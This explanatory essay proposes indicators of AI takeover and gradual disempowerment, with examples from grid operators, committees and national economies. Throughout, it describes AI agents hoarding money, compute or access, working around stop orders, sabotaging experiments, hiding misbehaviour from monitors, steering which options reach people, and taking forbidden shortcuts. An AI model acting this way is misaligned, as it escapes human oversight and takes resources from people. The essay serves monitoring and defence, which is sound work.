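People can watch for signs of an unintended takeover without agreeing on how likely it is. Researchers have proposed signs to track in single agents, organisations and whole societies, but few come with a threshold at which anyone has to act. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that neither company has proposed a threshold at which those figures would trigger limits.

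Trends usually matter more than single readings, as the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). A warning sign is therefore most useful when people measure it repeatedly in the same way.

### Signs in a single agent

An agent that holds more money, computing power or access than its task needs may be seeking power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a permission list of the actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one requires. A company could compare this list with its logs of what each agent bought, opened and kept. The company should be alarmed if an agent keeps access after its task ends, or gains access in a way the list does not allow.

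However, spare capacity can be sensible planning, and an agent can leave others short without breaking any limit, as the utility's agent did. Therefore, someone has to add up what all the agents in a region hold. If a thousand agents each book 0.05% of the region's storage, together they hold half of it, though no single booking looks unusual.

Resistance to being stopped is a more direct sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, recommends regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt a system. The means of halting it should not depend on the same AI. Even one case of an agent verifying a stop order and then working around it would be alarming. A refusal alone is harder to interpret, because the agent may suspect a forged order, as Claude did in the *SysAdmin* tests. An agent that obeys may have done so only because it recognised the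 drill.

Chan and colleagues would also count real incidents in which AI systems sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. A rising count could mean that agents are misbehaving more or that monitoring is getting better. To tell which, a company can instruct an AI system to subvert work in a closed copy of the company's systems and measure how often the monitors notice. If the monitors catch 30% of these attempts at first and 60% later, a rise from six recorded incidents to twelve would suggest that the real number stayed at about 20. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to catch as staged ones, which is probably optimistic.

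*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends assessing what agents could do to undermine control, how often they do it, and why. The relevant capabilities include evading oversight, persuading people, and earning or seizing money and computing power. It also recommends setting clear red lines and tracking precursors, such as whether agents can copy themselves or improve the software that runs them.

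It describes this kind of assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", because tests of separate abilities don't show that a system could combine them to escape control. It recommends little for gradual loss of control beyond studying the process and discussing how to keep institutions under human control, so its programme is much more useful for the resource route than for the delegation route.

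### Signs in an organisation

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple condition for having enough time:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose the utility's agent makes 300 decisions a day and each takes 10 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day, which requires seven people working eight-hour days. If the agent starts making 600 decisions a day and the utility hires no more reviewers, those seven people have less than six minutes for each decision.

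Suppose also that 2% of the decisions are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they have enough time but only half when they hurry. They used to catch 4.8 errors a day and miss 1.2. Now they catch six and miss six. Missed errors have risen fivefold, but managers see only the caught errors, which have risen by a quarter. Patent offices provide evidence for this effect. When examiners' promotions reduce the hours they get per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less likely to be valid.

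An organisation should be alarmed if its reviewers go for weeks with less time than they need. But review times can be misleading, since a reviewer may leave a case open while doing something else, and an easy case may need only a glance.

The override rate is even harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is not paying attention. It becomes informative only when the organisation also knows how often the system is wrong:

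| Overrides per 1,000 decisions | System errors per 1,000 decisions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Reviewers may have caught every error or none |
| 5 | 50 | Reviewers missed at least 45 errors |
| 50 | 5 | Reviewers rejected at least 45 correct decisions |
| 50 | 50 | Reviewers may have caught every error or none |

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends examining individual cases and the reasons for each rejection.

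A better test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests using this test to find out whether people are merely rubber-stamping an AI system's decisions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) uses planted errors to distinguish three things that can differ greatly: how carefully people think they supervised a coding agent, what they did to check its work, and whether they fixed the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them.

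A sensible threshold is the catch rate that managers assumed when they approved the delegation. If they assumed reviewers would catch 80% of errors but reviewers catch only 55%, the original case for delegating no longer holds. However, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. A commenter on the forum post adds that planted errors tend to resemble failures people already expect. Planted errors also can't show whether a reviewer who notices a real error would stay silent for fear of legal liability.

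Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can. If a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Staff could cram for the questions, so the auditors give short notice and ask what people understood when they approved the work.

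Even attentive reviewers who understand the work may never see the best option. Boudreaux uses the term "agenda control" for an AI system's power to shape which choices reach people. The utility's agent might always offer managers three battery contracts and never the option of buying none. To detect this, a separate team could draw up options for a sample of decisions without using AI. If managers regularly preferred an option that the system had left out, they would have less control than their override rate suggested. The team would have to check that its own options were practical, because the system might have had a good reason to leave one out.

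### A week without the system

An organisation can test whether it can manage without an AI system by working without it under safe conditions. Grid operators already run similar drills. NERC's *Standard EOP-008-1*, an older version of a North American reliability rule, requires an annual test of the plan for losing a control centre. Operators must record how long the switch to the backup takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. A later version, WECC's *EOP-008-2*, requires a plan that completes the switch within two hours. MRO's *Adding Realism to Back-up Control Center Drills* says that drills are the best way to test people and processes as well as equipment. But a backup control centre could run the same AI, so passing such a drill would not show that staff can manage without it.

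A test of dependence on AI could still be held yearly but last a week. One excellent engineer might get a utility through a two-hour test, but a week requires enough skilled people for every shift. If the utility needs three schedulers on each of 21 eight-hour shifts, and each person works five shifts, it needs 13 schedulers. A utility with only six could conclude that it depends on AI without running the test.

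The test might work like this:

1. Staff practise on a simulator, using records from a past heatwave.
2. In a mild season, they schedule the real grid for seven days without seeing the AI system's output. A separate safety team can see it and can step in.
3. Observers plant a few faulty forecasts and record whether the staff notice.
4. Managers change a priority, such as putting households ahead of data centres, and observers check that the schedule changes accordingly.

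The utility should decide in advance what each result would lead to:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Staff keep essential services running all week, even at a higher cost | The utility may delegate more |
| Staff pass but do clearly worse than the year before | The agent gets no new authority until managers find and correct the cause |
| The safety team has to step in, or staff can't carry out the new priority | The agent gets no new authority until staff pass a repeat test |
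| Managers consider the test too dangerous to run | The utility treats this as a failure |

The last rule resembles one in the comprehension audits, where work stays on hold if the audit meeting doesn't happen in time. While further delegation is halted, the utility would keep using the agent and train more people.

Yearly results would also show how quickly skills fade, which is hard to predict. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 9% of their capacity a year through disuse, but also tries values from 2% to 15%. Half the capacity would be gone in about seven years at 9%, 34 years at 2%, and four years at 15%.

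Staff who cope during a mild week might not cope during a heatwave, and they can prepare if they know when the test will happen. A hospital could run the same test one ward at a time, with the AI system checking for dangerous mistakes in the background, but patients might still receive slightly worse care that week.

Every utility in a region could also pass its own test while relying on the same 13 contractors. A regulator would have to test several at once, at least on a simulator, to discover that they could not all manage at the same time.

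### Signs in a society

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of income that go to labour and, separately, to AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics and culture, their indicators include the complexity of laws, the role of AI in making policy, and how much widely read or watched content people still create. They also argue that governments could stop needing taxpayers, and tracking taxes on work could help show whether this is happening. Tracking AI's share of scarce inputs such as energy and land could help show whether people are being outbid for them.

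| Sign | How to measure it | What would be alarming | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Pay for work as a share of national income | It falls by several points and does not recover with the economy | A few very high salaries could hide a fall, and monopolies could cause one without AI |
| State's dependence on labour taxes | Taxes on wages as a share of government revenue | It keeps falling while votes and protests change policy less often | A tax reform could lower it without weakening voters |
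| AI's share of scarce inputs | Electricity, chips and land that AI uses in each region | It rises, supply does not keep up, and households cut back on essentials | The AI may be serving those same households, and national averages can hide local shortages |
| AI's influence on laws and public debate | Records of AI drafting, and samples of popular content | Legislators can't explain the laws they pass, or voters can't get them changed | People may use AI only to polish their own ideas, and many laws were hard to read before AI |

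Nobody has established what level of any of these signs would mean that people had lost control. The signs can also conflict. If a government taxed AI companies and shared the money with citizens, its dependence on labour taxes would fall even though citizens were better protected from poverty. Citizens' ability to change the policy would matter more than the source of the revenue. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* is an attempt to collect such indicators in one place.

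### Telling help from displacement

Kulveit and colleagues set three research priorities: distinguishing helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, finding tipping points, and measuring whether interventions work.

Figures on AI adoption don't show whether AI is helping people or displacing them. The forum post notes that someone who uses AI to write all their code has not necessarily lost any important power, and it suggests interviewing users and testing whether they can predict what the system will do. Another test is to change what people ask for and see whether the outcome changes. If a city council votes to protect households from blackouts and the electricity schedule stays the same, the council has lost influence, even if the system seems helpful.

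*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses the mathematics of group decisions to find tipping points. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many members of the minimal ones are human. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

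A committee of five people that votes by majority shows how suddenly control can shift as AI systems gain votes:

| AI systems with a vote | Votes needed | Can the five people decide alone? | Can the AI systems decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Yes, if any three agree | No |
| 2 | 4 | Yes, if any four agree | No |
| 4 | 5 | Only if all five agree | No |
| 6 | 6 | No | Yes, if all six agree |

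Real institutions are harder to analyse because influence doesn't always come with a vote. While the human members still have a majority, they might also vote to remove the AI systems, so reaching the tipping point depends on whether the humans notice in time.

Researchers could test some interventions with controlled trials. For example, they could randomly choose half of a hospital's departments to work without AI one day a month, then compare the two groups' results in the yearly test. They couldn't do this with a national tax or a treaty, so the evidence on those would be weaker.

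*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might reveal a slow loss of control before the worst effects occur. An army could record how much time officers get to review each target, how often they reject one, and how well they perform without AI. A steady decline in all three would be a warning even if each year's figures looked acceptable.

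Fujimoto and Benz say that researchers first need a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment in military systems. Forecasters also have no past case of permanent disempowerment by AI to calibrate against. As in the committee, a small further change could remove control after the trend had looked harmless for years.

### Responses and the cost of acting alone

Limiting permissions is the natural response to agents that gather too much. The Singapore Consensus lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let a system act without case-by-case approval where people have set limits in advance and can quickly reverse its actions. The main objection is that tight limits slow work and can block the approved way to finish a job. In the office tests, blocking the approved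 way made forbidden shortcuts much more common, so limits need to come with an accepted way to report a blocked job.

If staff are losing the ability to work without AI, the organisation can rehearse working without it. This means paying to maintain skills that produce little in a normal year. A grid operator with a regional monopoly can recover the cost from its customers if the regulator agrees, but a trading firm might lose business to rivals that skip the rehearsals.

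Incident reporting would help regulators notice when several companies' agents are resisting control or taking resources. The Singapore Consensus says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that shared reports could prevent repeats. But the companies that look hardest for incidents and report them most honestly will appear the least safe. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Companies would then have less to lose by reporting honestly, but the public would not learn which company had the problem.

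Redistribution is the most direct response when labour's share of income falls or people can no longer afford scarce resources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors. The main objection is that people would come to depend on a state that no longer needed them. Paying people to work could preserve some of their bargaining power, but only if the work mattered. A clerk the state pays to approve every AI decision would have no more leverage than someone receiving a benefit.

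All these measures are harder to sustain when rivals don't adopt them. As in the market example, a safeguard that slows a firm's growth slightly would take decades to reduce its market share by much, but one that slows growth a lot could do so in about a dozen years. Individual firms can therefore probably afford logs, drills and incident reports, but they may not survive if they keep people in decisions that all their competitors automate.

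Countries face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the countries with the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Costlier limits also create a greater incentive to get around them. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

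Agreements could ease this competition if each side could check that the others complied. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforcing a nuclear treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement exists for the behaviour of an AI system. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, and AI may be even harder to inspect because software is intangible and changes quickly. Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying limits on the computing power used for military AI, which inspectors might be able to measure.

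Some argue that countries may benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep people in control of weapons. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Rivals could invite one another to watch drills in which staff work without AI. A country could stage a drill with people who had no real authority, so inspectors would also need to know who makes the decisions on an ordinary day.
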